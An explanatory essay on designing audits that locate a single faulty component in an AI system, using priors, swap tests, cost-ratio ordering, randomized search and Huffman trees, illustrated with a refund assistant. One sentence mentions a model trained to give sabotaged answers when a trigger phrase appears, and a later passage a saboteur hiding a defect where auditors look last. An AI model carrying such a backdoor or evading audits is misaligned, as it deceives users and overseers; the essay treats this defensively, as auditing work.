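# Designing audits and test batteries that locate hidden defects in AI systems at least cost

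## What is searched for, and what a test can say

Fault location is the task of finding which part of a faulty system causes its failure. It arises wherever a system has many parts and examining each one takes a lot of work. Telephone engineers and mechanics have long faced it, and so do the people who run AI systems, where a wrong answer may come from the model, an outdated document, a tool or the program that connects them. Someone who knows only that the system is faulty can usually find the fault with less work than examining every part in turn, because some parts are more likely to be at fault than others and one test can give information about many parts at once.

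The *defect* is the fault the tester is looking for, and a *candidate* is one place where it might be. An *inspection* checks a single candidate, while a *shared test* gives information about several. Every test has a cost. Each candidate has a probability of containing the defect before testing starts, and these probabilities form the *prior*. An *outcome table* lists the result each test would give for each candidate if the defect were there. The tester may choose all the tests before seeing any results (a *fixed battery*) or choose each test based on earlier results (an *adaptive procedure*). In either case, the tester may try to reduce the *worst-case cost*, which is the cost when the defect is in the candidate where finding it costs the most, or the *expected cost*, which is the average over the prior.

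### Pooled blood and telephone exchanges

The shared test goes back to the Second World War, when the United States was testing the blood of every man called up for service for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing the samples of several men and analysing the mixture once. A clean pool clears everyone in it. After a positive pool the laboratory tests each member separately. Suppose a share *p* of the men are infected and the pools hold *n* men each. A pool then contains at least one infected man with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the number of analyses per man comes to

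1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

against exactly one under individual testing. With *p* at 1% and pools of 11, this is 0.09 + 0.10, or about a fifth of the work. The saving shrinks as infection becomes commoner: at 15% the best pools hold three men and still need 72% as many analyses, and at 30% they need 99%. Pooling therefore pays on two conditions, which Dorfman stated: defects must be rare, and one observation of the group must be easier to get than separate observations of its members.

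Around 1960, engineers took up the related problem of finding a single fault in a single machine. *An Optimum Policy for Detecting a Fault in a Complex System* (Gluss, 1959) describes a system of modules with parts inside them, with a hi-fi set as the simplest example. *Optimum search routines for automatic fault location* (Firstman and Gluss, 1959) gives the order of tests that finds first the faulty module and then the faulty component in the shortest time. In *Automatic Trouble Diagnosis of Complex Logic Circuits*, Tsiang and Ulrich (1962) of Bell Laboratories produced an outcome table for a real machine, the control unit of an experimental telephone exchange in Morris, Illinois. They planted over 50,000 faults in it, one at a time, ran about 900 diagnostic tests on each, and had a computer sort the results into a printed dictionary of 1,290 pages. A maintenance worker could look up the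 pattern of failed tests to find which plug-in circuit package to replace.

### The refund assistant

In this example, a company's customer-service assistant has begun to quote wrong refund terms, such as telling a customer who has 30 days to return a purchase that he has 14. The engineers have saved a conversation that reproduces the failure, and exactly one of eight components is at fault. The prior probability of being at fault is 0.40 for the index of policy documents (A), which the team rebuilt last week; 0.20 for the retriever that picks passages from the index (B); 0.10 each for the standing instructions to the language model (C) and the model itself (D); and 0.05 each for the tool that looks up orders (E), the refund calculator (F), the store of earlier messages (G) and the program that formats the reply (H).

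In an inspection, an engineer examines one component and finds out whether it contains the defect. In a shared test, engineers swap a group of components for known-good versions, such as those that ran before the trouble began, and rerun the saved conversation. If the failure vanishes, the defect is in the group; otherwise, it is among the components they left in place. In the part of the outcome table below, 1 means that the inspection finds the defect or the failure vanishes, and 0 means that the inspection is clean or the failure persists.

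| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prior* | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rerun, nothing swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap A, C, E, G | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The full table is much longer, because eight components form 255 possible groups to swap. But swapping a group divides the candidates in the same way as swapping all the other components. For example, swapping A through D gives the same division as swapping E through H. Only 127 different divisions therefore remain.

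Suppose the engineers swap A and B and the failure persists. They strike out every candidate with a 1 in that row of the table, which removes A and B, and divide the remaining prior probabilities by their sum, 0.40. C and D rise from 0.10 to 0.25 each, and E to H rise from 0.05 to 0.125 each.

Each column shows the pattern of results that a defect in that place would produce, so these tests cannot distinguish two candidates with identical columns. In the rows above, E and G have identical columns, as do F and H, so an engineer who ran all five tests might still be left with two candidates. The Morris dictionary had the same limitation. Tsiang and Ulrich obtained 10,315 different patterns, of which 73% pointed to a single package, 13% to two, and about 14% to three or more.

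Anyone can fill in the outcome table for swaps by reasoning, but most other tests require experiments. The Morris engineers' control unit was too complex for them to predict which tests a given fault would affect, and the diagnostic program and dictionary together took about 12 man-years. In a recent AI counterpart, *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) planted 23 kinds of fault in a six-component system built around a language model and ran 100 trials of each scenario. It measured how far each fault spread and how soon monitoring caught it. An outcome table would also need the pattern of test results that each fault produces.

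### Detecting, locating and estimating

The first test in the table, the plain rerun, has the same entry in every column because the wrong refund terms appear whichever component is to blame. It is therefore useful for *detecting* a defect (showing that one exists) but not for *locating* it (showing which candidate it is). A test helps to locate a defect only if its result would differ between candidates.

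Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, describe this gap in systems that chain several neural networks together. End-to-end tests show that the chain failed but not where, and tests of each network in isolation miss faults that arise when the networks interact. They propose checking every component while the whole system runs, for instance by adding fog to an image and seeing whether the object detector still finds the same objects. But the first component to fail its check may not be the source of the fault, since an earlier component may have passed on an error that its own check was too loose to catch.

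How useful it is to know a defect's location depends on what happens next. In an experiment in *Agent System Operations* (2026), a locating procedure found the exact step that caused the fault in all 72 faulty runs of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. Yet it repaired only two more runs, a difference well within chance (p = 0.50), and shortened recovery by 1.24 execution steps.

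*Estimating* a failure rate is a different task, and it needs a random sample. If the company draws 1,000 refund conversations at random and finds 30 wrong answers, its estimate is 3%. An engineer hunting for the defect would instead pick late returns and sale items, where she expects trouble, and might find 20 wrong answers in 100. That result proves the defect exists but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary traffic. A low average also doesn't rule out a severe local fault, since the same 3% could come from a 60% failure rate on a kind of request that makes up a twentieth of the total. Dorfman drew a similar distinction for factories, where a sample is enough to reject a batch with too many defective items but not to remove every defective item.

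### Candidates in AI systems, and the price of checking them

The candidates in the refund assistant are its components, as they were in Paul and Nandy's test system, which had a query router, retriever, reranker, language model, tool executor and orchestrator (the program that directs the others). When an agent ends a long task with a wrong result, the candidates are the steps of its run. When a system worked in March and fails in June, the candidates are the versions in between. A model may also do badly only on some kinds of input, such as refund questions about two orders at once. Such a kind of input is a *failure mode* if the system's performance on it falls below a stated threshold. Behaviours that training may have put into a model, such as giving sabotaged answers whenever a certain phrase appears, are the hardest candidates to list, because nobody can enumerate all the phrases and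 habits in advance.

The audit's designer must also decide how finely to divide the system. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026), a study of systems made of many small networked services, defines the root cause as the minimal component that directly triggers the failure, which may be a whole service or one physical machine. A coarser division needs fewer tests but leaves more work for whoever repairs the system. Knowing that the retriever is broken may be enough for an engineer who can replace it, but otherwise she may still have to find the fault inside it.

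The cost of an inspection varies just as much. Inspecting a component mostly takes engineers' time. Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988) counted this time in minutes in their study of motorcycle engine diagnosis, *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*. Their mechanics' estimates differed by up to a factor of three, but the mechanics agreed on the order of the checks from quickest to slowest. A swap requires a working older version and a rerun, which means paying for model calls. For kinds of input, the main expense is often the *judge*, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A lawyer who knows refund rules costs far more per answer than a second language model, but probably makes fewer mistakes. For simplicity, the refund example begins with every test at the same price.

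### Where the prior comes from

Component A starts at 0.40 largely because the team had just rebuilt it, and recent changes are usually the best clue. After users complained that Claude's responses had worsened, the investigation in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the products around the model. Anthropic could also confirm immediately that its API and inference layer, which serve the model's answers, were unaffected. This ruled out many candidates at the start of the search.

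Incident logs are a second source, and often a weaker one. Paul and Nandy sorted 150 incidents by where they began and found 25.3% in retrieval, 20.7% in generation, 19.3% in tools, 18.7% in orchestration and 16.0% in the integration of components. These shares are so close that a team using them as its prior would have little idea where to look first. Paul and Nandy also assembled the sample themselves, largely from open-source projects, and included only incidents with a documented root cause. A company's own log, even a short one, is likely to be a better guide to its system.

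Experience of past faults has the same weakness. The mechanics who agreed on the order of costs disagreed sharply on the probabilities, and could not even agree which part failed most often. Kalagnanam and Henrion suggest this was because mechanics at dealerships mostly saw new motorcycles, while those in garages saw old ones. Whatever its source, the prior should take the symptom into account. Firstman and Gluss did this in *Optimum Search Routines for Automatic Fault Location*, the journal version of their work, by computing the probabilities from the parts' failure rates and then weighting them by the symptoms. For example, if a reply is fluent but gives the wrong number of days, the formatting program is unlikely to be at fault, however often it has failed before.

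### One defect, a complete list, reliable results

The arithmetic so far assumes that there is exactly one defect, that it is on the list and that every test result is correct. The first assumption was sound at Morris, where the machine continually compared its two control units and ran routine tests at least once a second, so Tsiang and Ulrich could expect to catch one fault before the next developed. AI systems often lack that protection. In the incidents that Paul and Nandy collected, crashes took 12 minutes to notice on average. Silent failures, in which the system keeps producing plausible but wrong output, took 4.2 days, which is ample time for another defect to develop. NASA (1997) rejected the single-fault assumption as unrealistic for systems that tolerate faults or are seldom maintained, such as the Hubble telescope.

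Swap tests are especially unreliable when there are two defects. Suppose A and F are both faulty and either alone produces the wrong terms. The engineers swap A through D, the failure persists because of F, and they wrongly rule out A. If they then swap E through H, the failure persists because of A. No column of the table has a 0 in both rows, so the two tests together rule out every component, and this contradiction is the engineers' only warning. A pooled blood test does not have this problem, since one infected man makes the pool positive however many others are infected.

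Unreliable results are just as common. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses over the same weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, corrupted some outputs and favoured poorer responses. When a fault is intermittent, a rerun may succeed by luck, and the engineers will credit whatever they swapped.

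A defect may lie in something nobody thought to put on the list, such as the policy page from which the index takes its text. It may also be a mismatch between two components that each work correctly on their own. In one incident that Paul and Nandy report, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model (the model that turns text into vectors for comparison), while the part that encodes users' queries kept the old one. For nine days, until a user complained, the retriever returned mostly irrelevant documents and the generator wrote fluent answers from them. An engineer who inspected the index and the query encoder separately could have found no fault in either.

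The remedy is to add a candidate, "none of these", with its own prior probability. Without it, clean inspections of A to G would raise the probability that H is defective to 1, although nobody has inspected H. Suppose "none of these" has a prior of 0.05 and the other eight priors are scaled down so that the total stays at 1, which puts H at 0.0475. After the same seven clean inspections, the probability is 0.0475/0.0975, or 49%, for H and 51% for "none of these". The engineers should therefore inspect H before they replace it. Kalagnanam and Henrion included this precaution in their procedure, testing the last part even when all the others had proved sound.

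The extra candidate also makes a previously useless test useful. Swapping all eight components at once cannot show which one is defective, but if the failure persists, the defect lies outside the list. If the failure disappears even though all eight components passed inspection, the most likely cause is a mismatch between components, and the engineers should start swapping them in pairs.

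## Worst-case and expected cost when places are inspected one at a time

Suppose the engineers working on the refund assistant have no older versions to swap in and can only inspect components one by one. Each inspection correctly shows whether a component is defective, and the search ends when they see the defect. As before, they inspect the last component even when the other seven have proved sound. They only have to decide the order of inspection.

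A *decision rule* is a criterion for comparing inspection orders. The engineers can choose the order with the *least expected cost* or the one with the *least worst-case cost*. If they draw the order at random instead, they work out the average cost over the draw for each place the defect could be, and try to make the highest of these averages as low as possible. If they have a fixed *budget*, they can choose the inspections most likely to find the defect within it.

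At one hour per inspection, the order A to H takes one hour if the defect is in A, two if it is in B, and so on up to eight. Its expected cost is

Suppose a system has one defect, which is in one of eight places, and each place takes one hour to inspect. The probability of finding the defect there is 0.40 for the first place, 0.20 for the second, 0.10 for each of the next two, and 0.05 for each of the last four. Inspecting the places in that order until the defect is found takes an average of 0.40 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × (3 + 4) + 0.05 × (5 + 6 + 7 + 8) = 2.80 hours.

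The worst case is 8 hours for every fixed order, since some component has to come last and the defect may be there. The engineers therefore can't use the worst-case rule to choose between fixed orders. The rule starts to matter when they randomise the order, or when they can use shared tests, which differ in their worst cases.

### Probability divided by cost

When all inspections take the same time, the engineers should start with the component most likely to contain the defect. Suppose instead that inspecting A takes 10 hours, because someone has to compare thousands of indexed passages with the original documents, while the other inspections take one hour each. Although A is still the most likely place for the defect, the search takes an average of 11.8 hours if they inspect A first and only 8.6 hours if they inspect it last.

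The general rule comes from swapping two neighbours in the order. Call them *j* and *k*, with probabilities *p*ⱼ and *p*ₖ and costs *c*ⱼ and *c*ₖ, and let *Q* be the probability that the search gets as far as this pair. If *j* comes first, the engineers pay for *j* with probability *Q*, and for *k* only if the defect was not in *j*. The pair then adds this much to the expected cost:

*j* first: *c*ⱼ*Q* + *c*ₖ(*Q* − *p*ⱼ)

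*k* first: *c*ₖ*Q* + *c*ⱼ(*Q* − *p*ₖ)

Swapping *j* and *k* does not change the expected cost of inspecting the components before them or after them, because the engineers reach the later components only if both *j* and *k* are sound. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *c*ⱼ*p*ₖ − *c*ₖ*p*ⱼ. If this difference is negative, *j* should come first, and it is negative exactly when *p*ⱼ/*c*ⱼ is greater than *p*ₖ/*c*ₖ. A swap therefore improves any order in which a component has a lower ratio than the one after it. The order with the lowest expected cost runs from the highest ratio of probability to cost down to the lowest, and tied components can go in either order.

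In the example, the ratio is 0.20 per hour for B, 0.10 for C and D, 0.05 for E to H and 0.04 for A. A therefore comes last, though inspecting it just before H would raise the average by only 0.1 hours, to 8.7. If inspecting A took less than 8 hours, it would move ahead of E to H, and below 2 hours it would come first. The 8.6-hour average includes the 10 hours that the engineers spend confirming a defect in A after they have cleared everything else. If they were certain their list was complete, they could skip that inspection, and the average would fall to 4.6 hours.

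Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, traces the rule to an exercise in Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) and to Smith's rule (1956) for ordering jobs on a machine. Blackwell later extended the search rule to inspections that can miss their target. Smith sought to minimise the sum of each job's finishing time multiplied by its weight, and expected search cost is the same sum with probabilities as the weights.

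Because the two problems match, results about job scheduling also show how much harm bad estimates can do. Ayalon and Cohen (2026) prove in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that the cost of an order based on estimated costs is at most √α times that of the best order. Here α is the largest factor by which any estimate is too low, multiplied by the largest factor by which any is too high. If every estimate is between half and double the true cost, α is at most 4, so the order costs at most twice as much as the best one. If all the estimates are too low by the same factor, the order stays the same and the cost does not increase.

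Ayalon and Cohen state their result for errors in the costs, but it also holds for errors in the probabilities. Expected cost is the sum, over all candidates, of each candidate's probability times the total cost of the inspections up to and including that candidate. Reversing the order and swapping the probabilities with the costs leaves this sum unchanged, so the same bound applies.

The proof assumes that the cost of each inspection doesn't depend on its position in the order. This assumption fails if an engineer who has just opened the index can check the retriever in half the usual time. The same problem arises when a robot searches for a lost object, because the cost of looking in a place depends on where the robot is. Partly for this reason, *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) treats the ratio as a heuristic and does not claim that the resulting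 search has the lowest cost.

Some inspections may also have to wait for others, for example if nobody can judge the retriever until the index has passed. Finding the best order is then NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) notes that fast methods can find an order that costs at most twice as much as the best one. With eight components, the engineers don't need these methods because a computer can try all 40,320 orders.

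### The mechanics' rules

Experienced troubleshooters already have their own order for making checks, and the ratio is worth computing only if it improves on that order. Kalagnanam and Henrion tested this with the motorcycle mechanics mentioned earlier. They took five common symptoms, such as an engine that turns over but doesn't start, each with four to six possible causes. They asked three mechanics for the order of checks that would find the fault fastest. One refused, saying that he could locate such faults from how the engine looked and sounded. The other two gave their orders and estimated how long each check took and how likely each cause was. For each mechanic and symptom, Kalagnanam and Henrion used the mechanic's own estimates to compute the expected time of his order and of the order given by the ratio.

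For poor idling, the second mechanic's estimates were as follows.

| Cause | Minutes to check | Probability | Mechanic's order | Order by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed adjustment | 15 | 0.263 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 0.105 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the accelerating pump | 30 | 0.105 | 4 | 4 |

He left the air leak until third, although he thought it the most likely cause and no other check was quicker. His order took 50 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the order by ratio. Over all five symptoms, the average saving was 16.5% for the first mechanic and 12% for the second, or about 14% overall. In three of the ten comparisons, the mechanic's order was already as good as the order by ratio. In another, ordering by ratio cut the expected time from 18.5 minutes to 9.

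These times were calculated, not measured in actual repairs. Kalagnanam and Henrion scored both orders with the same numbers they had used to compute the ratios, so the order by ratio could not have come out slower. The 14% therefore measures how far the mechanics' habits departed from their own beliefs about times and probabilities. If those beliefs were wrong, the habits might have been better than they looked. Kalagnanam and Henrion tested this by giving every estimate a range of error, and the order by ratio kept its advantage until the estimates were uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in each direction.

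Both mechanics agreed that they could do the checks in the new orders. The second accepted that his new order was quicker, but the first rejected his because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine. This may be sensible if following the chain makes later checks easier, which the model leaves out. Kalagnanam and Henrion also wondered whether the mechanics had been trying to save time, since a workshop that charges for diagnosis earns more when diagnosis is slow.

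The study supports a quick habit for teams with a faulty AI system. Before they start, they can list how long each component would take to inspect and how likely it is to be faulty, then check whether their planned order fits those numbers. Putting the numbers in a table is enough to reveal the second mechanic's mistake.

### What a random order guarantees

Calculating the ratio requires probabilities, and the engineers may not have any they trust. They can still guarantee an average search time by inspecting the components in random order. If there are eight components and each takes an hour to inspect, the defective one is equally likely to be in any position, so the search takes (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8 = 4.5 hours on average, wherever the defect is. As Lidbetter notes, the engineers can also arrange the components in a circle, pick a starting point at random and work their way round, instead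 of shuffling the whole list.

A fixed order also averages 4.5 hours if all eight components are equally likely to be defective, but if they are not, the search may take 8 hours every time. A random order averages 4.5 hours whichever component is defective, because the engineers randomize the order themselves. It can still take 8 hours if the defective component happens to come last.

With unequal costs, a plain shuffle no longer gives the same expected search time for every location. If A takes 10 hours and the others one hour each, the search averages 13.5 hours when the defect is in A and 9 when it is in any other component. To equalize these averages, the engineers have to inspect A early more often. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) describes a simple method, which is to draw the first component with probability proportional to its cost and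 then inspect the rest in random order. Here A comes first with probability 10/17, and each of the others with probability 1/17.

To see what this guarantees, write *c*ⱼ for the cost of inspecting component *j* and *C*, in italics, for the total cost of inspecting everything. Suppose the defect is in *j*. With probability *c*ⱼ/*C* the engineers start there and pay only *c*ⱼ. With probability *c*ᵢ/*C* they start with some other component *i*. Each of the remaining components then has an even chance of coming before *j*, so on average they pay

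*c*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + (*C* − *c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)/2.

Weighting these costs by their probabilities and adding them up gives

(*C*² + Σ*c*²)/(2*C*),

where Σ*c*² is the sum of the squared costs. The cost of *j* has dropped out, so the average is the same wherever the defect is. In the example *C* is 17 and Σ*c*² is 107, which gives 396/34, or 11.65 hours. One can check this directly for a defect in A. The engineers start with A with probability 10/17 and pay 10 hours; otherwise they pay one hour for the first component, 10 for A and 3 on average for those in between. The average is (10 × 10 + 7 × 14)/17, which is again 11.65.

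No other way of drawing the order guarantees a lower expected cost. The proof treats the search as a game against an opponent, the Hider, who places the defect to make the search cost as much as possible. Suppose the Hider chooses each component with probability proportional to its cost, *c*ⱼ/*C*. For any order of inspection, the expected cost is then 1/*C* times a sum that contains each component's squared cost once and the product of each pair of costs once. This sum is the same for every order, because swapping two components does not change their product. Since *C*² contains each square once and each product twice, the sum is (*C*² + Σ*c*²)/2. Every order therefore has an expected cost of exactly (*C*² + Σ*c*²)/(2*C*) against this Hider, so the engineers cannot guarantee a lower one in general.

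A prior proportional to cost is therefore the least favourable one the engineers could face. It makes the ratio of probability to cost the same for every component, so they gain nothing by choosing the order. Under any other prior the ratios differ, and the engineers can save time by inspecting components with higher ratios first. The component that takes longest to inspect must be the most likely to contain the defect, because the engineers would otherwise leave it until last and usually not have to inspect it. In the example, the least favourable prior gives A a probability of 0.59. The engineers' own prior gives it 0.40, so they can reduce their expected cost to 8.6 hours.

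### Choosing a rule

If the prior comes from records, such as a log of the system's past incidents, the engineers should minimise expected cost, because their average cost over many searches will approach it even though some searches will be long. They should check that the prior puts the candidates in roughly the right order, since that determines how long they search. Suppose B is defective and two forecasting models both give it a probability of 0.20. One spreads the remaining 0.80 evenly over the other seven components, so the engineers inspect B first. The other gives 0.25 each to A, C and D, so B comes fourth and the search takes four hours instead of one. *Log loss*, a common score for forecasts, is the same for both models because it depends only on the probability given to the true answer. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from search cost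 itself. Across 597 image classifiers for medical data, this score predicted the cost of diagnosis better than the standard scores did.

A random order is easier to justify if the prior is guesswork. It also makes sense if somebody may have hidden the defect on purpose, since a saboteur who knows the auditor's fixed order will put the defect in the place inspected last. Most teams, however, have at least a hint about where the defect is. The engineers may suspect A or B without being able to say how strongly.

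Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out how much time engineers can save or lose by relying on such a hint. The engineers search the suspected components first with some probability and the others first the rest of the time, using a random order within each group. At one hour per inspection, always starting with A and B takes 1.5 hours on average if the hint is right and 5.5 if it is wrong, compared with 4.5 either way if they ignore it. If they start with A and B three times in four, the averages are 3 and 5 hours. No method can improve on both figures at once. For each extra hour they spend if the hint is wrong, they save three if it is right, so following the hint reduces the average time as long as it has more than a one in four chance of being right. This threshold equals the suspected components' share of the total inspection time, two hours out of eight, and the same test can be used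 in other cases. When A's inspection is slow, A alone accounts for 10 of the 17 hours, so a hint that points to A should be at least 59% reliable before anyone starts there.

When the budget is fixed, the aim is to maximize the chance of finding the defect within it. With three hours and equal costs, the engineers inspect A, B and one of C and D, and have a 70% chance of success. With unequal costs, inspecting in order of ratio may not give the best chance. Suppose A takes 10 hours to inspect and they have 12. If they go by ratio, they inspect B to H in seven hours and don't have enough time left for A, so their chance of success is 60%. If they inspect A, B and C instead, it is 70%. Choosing the set with the highest total probability that fits the budget is the *knapsack problem*, which is also NP-hard, though a computer solves it instantly for eight components. This rule suits a team that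 has a fixed release date and a fallback if it finds nothing in time, such as switching off the assistant's refund answers. It doesn't account for how soon within the budget the defect turns up.

### When the harm grows during the search

A wrong refund policy costs the company money until someone finds the defect. If every defect costs the same amount per hour, minimising the expected time to find it also minimises the expected loss. If some defects cost more per hour than others, the engineers should multiply each probability by the hourly loss before dividing by the inspection time. Suppose a defect in the refund calculator, F, would cost five times as much per hour as a defect elsewhere. F's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and if every inspection takes an hour, F moves from the last four places in the inspection order to second, behind A.

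The ratio stops being reliable if the damage accelerates, for instance because other systems copy the wrong terms and have to be corrected later. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the hours elapsed and inspecting A takes 10 hours. Leaving A until last gives an expected damage of 123.4 units. The best order puts A fourth, after B, C and D, which reduces the expected damage to 117.4 units but lengthens the average search from 8.6 to 9.0 hours. The engineers accept the slightly longer average search because it makes them less likely to find the defect very late.

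There is no equally simple formula for such cases. *The local-global conjecture for scheduling with non-linear cost* (2013) reports that researchers then knew little about how hard it is to find the best order when cost does not grow in proportion to time. The engineers may also not know how the damage will grow. Epstein, Levin and colleagues (2012), in *Universal Sequencing on an Unreliable Machine*, looked for a single order that does reasonably well however the cost grows. Megow (2015), in *Robustness and Approximation for Universal Sequencing*, constructed orders whose cost is at most four times that of the best order, as long as the cost never falls with time. That guarantee is loose, so with only a few components it is better to compare the orders under two or three plausible patterns of growth and see whether the best one changes.

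### Do worst-case rules waste effort on remote possibilities?

A worst-case rule can make an engineer spend time on places where the defect almost certainly isn't. Suppose A takes 10 hours to inspect and, according to good records, has a 1% chance of containing the defect, with the other components sharing the rest in the same proportions as before. The order by ratio then takes 3.1 hours on average. The random order with the best guarantee takes 11.65 hours, because it begins with A 59% of the time, whatever the records show.

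Someone defending the rule can reply that it was never meant for this situation, but for protecting engineers who have no sound basis for calling a possibility remote. People who call something remote are often guessing, as the mechanics' conflicting probabilities suggest, and if the defect is in A, the order by ratio takes 17 hours. But inspecting B to H and then A takes at most 7 hours unless the defect is in A, so the engineers need a real reason to fear A before the guarantee is worth the extra time. Possible sabotage would be such a reason, since a saboteur would count on A's long inspection.

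The engineers can meet more of the objection by changing what they minimise. If A is defective, they have to spend 10 hours inspecting it whatever order they choose, so it seems odd to count those hours against the order. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017) suggests counting total search time when an adversary hid the object, and *regret* when nature did. Regret is the extra time the searcher spends because she doesn't know the location, which here is the time spent inspecting sound components. To keep the highest average regret as low as possible, the engineers choose the *last* component at random, with probability proportional to its inspection time, and inspect the others first in random order. A now comes last 59% of the time, whereas the guarantee on total time put it first 59% of the time.

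The table compares the possible orders when A takes 10 hours, using the original prior of 0.40 for A. The figures are average hours.

| Order of inspection | Defect in A | Defect in H | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to H, then A (by ratio) | 17.00 | 7.00 | 8.60 |
| A, then B to H | 10.00 | 17.00 | 11.80 |
| Plain random order | 13.50 | 9.00 | 10.80 |
| First component drawn by cost | 11.65 | 11.65 | 11.65 |
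| Last component drawn by cost | 15.35 | 6.35 | 9.95 |

When the defect is accidental and the prior is doubtful, choosing the last component at random, weighted by inspection time, is a reasonable compromise. It takes 1.35 hours longer on average than the order by ratio if the prior is right. Wherever the defect is, the engineers spend at most 5.35 hours on average inspecting sound components, but with the order by ratio they spend 7 hours on them whenever the defect is in A, the most likely location according to their prior.

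## Choosing each test after seeing the last result

Suppose the engineers get their known-good older versions back, so they can use swap tests again and choose each group to swap based on the results so far. Assume for now that they can swap any group, every swap costs the same, there is exactly one defect, and every result is reliable.

The simplest adaptive procedure is *halving*. The engineers swap A, B, C and D. If the failure vanishes, the defect is in one of those four; otherwise it is in E, F, G or H. They then swap two of the four remaining candidates, and finally one of the last two. Three tests locate the defect wherever it is, whereas inspecting one component at a time can take eight.

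The advantage of halving grows quickly with the number of candidates. Inspecting 1,000 candidates in random order takes 500.5 inspections on average, while halving takes at most 10 tests. For a million candidates, halving takes at most 20. In general, halving *n* candidates takes at most log₂ *n* tests, rounded up. No procedure that uses only yes/no tests has a lower worst case, because *k* tests can produce at most 2ᵏ different patterns of results and each candidate needs its own pattern.

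### Fitting the tests to the prior

Halving doesn't use the prior, so the engineers need three tests to find a defect in A, even though they suspected A from the start. They can lower the average by reaching likely candidates in fewer tests and unlikely ones in more. *Huffman's construction*, from data compression, gives the tree with the lowest expected number of tests. It builds the tree from the bottom up by merging the two least likely candidates into one, adding their probabilities, and repeating until only one remains.

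In the refund assistant, E and F merge into a group with probability 0.10, and so do G and H. C and D then merge into a group of 0.20, and E–F and G–H merge into another. Those two groups merge into one of 0.40. B, now the least likely item at 0.20, merges with A to make 0.60, and the last merger joins the 0.60 and 0.40 groups.

Each merger is a test, read in reverse order. The engineers first swap A and B together. If the failure vanishes, they swap A alone to decide between the two. If it persists, they swap C and D, and if it still persists, E and F. The probability of each merged group is the chance that the engineers will need the test that divides it, so the average number of tests is the sum of those probabilities:

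0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.60 + 1.00 = 2.60.

The construction is optimal because if a tree reaches an unlikely candidate in fewer tests than a likely one, swapping the two improves the tree. The two least likely candidates can therefore be placed side by side at the bottom and treated as a single candidate until the last test.

How low could any tree go? A candidate that takes *d* tests to reach uses up a share 2⁻ᵈ of the possible patterns of results, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Under that limit, the average is lowest when each candidate's share equals its probability *p*, which means giving it log₂(1/*p*) tests. The average is then

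*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*),

the *entropy* of the prior, measured in bits. Here it is 2.52 bits. Ideally A would take 1.32 tests and H would take 4.32, but tests come in whole numbers, so the engineers have to settle for 2.60. The loss from rounding is always small: Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, recall the classical result that the best tree averages less than one test more than the entropy.

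| Procedure | Average tests | Most tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect one at a time, likeliest first | 2.80 | 8 |
| Halving | 3.00 | 3 |
| Huffman tree, A and B first | 2.60 | 4 |
| Huffman tree, A first and then B | 2.60 | 5 |

The last row comes from breaking a tie differently during the mergers. Both Huffman trees have the same average, so the engineers may as well take the one with the lower maximum. With so few candidates and so strong a prior, shared tests mainly shorten the long searches and barely improve the average over plain inspection.

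The figure for plain inspection includes a final check of H, while in the trees H is identified by elimination. Elimination is risky if the list of candidates may be incomplete, because the tree that starts with A and B reaches H after four swaps, none of which removed the failure. Swapping H as a fifth test shows whether H is the cause and raises the average only to 2.65. The other seven candidates don't need an extra test, because at least one swap on the way to each of them removed the failure.

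A stricter team might stop only when swapping a single component removes the failure, which would also expose a mismatch between two sound components. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) points out that the parlour game requires this kind of confirmation but Huffman's construction does not, and that adding confirming questions to a Huffman tree may not give the best tree. In the refund example, adding them to the tree that starts with A and B raises its average to 3.0. The engineers could get an average of 2.7 by swapping A, then B, then C, E and F together, and then swapping whichever three remain one by one, starting with the most likely.

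### Candidates in a line

Huffman's construction may require testing any group of candidates, and most groups are impractical to test when there are many candidates. But the candidates often have a natural order, like the changes made to a system between March and June or the steps of an agent's run. With the system changes, running the version from the end of April shows whether the defect was introduced before May, and undoing one change shows whether that change caused it.

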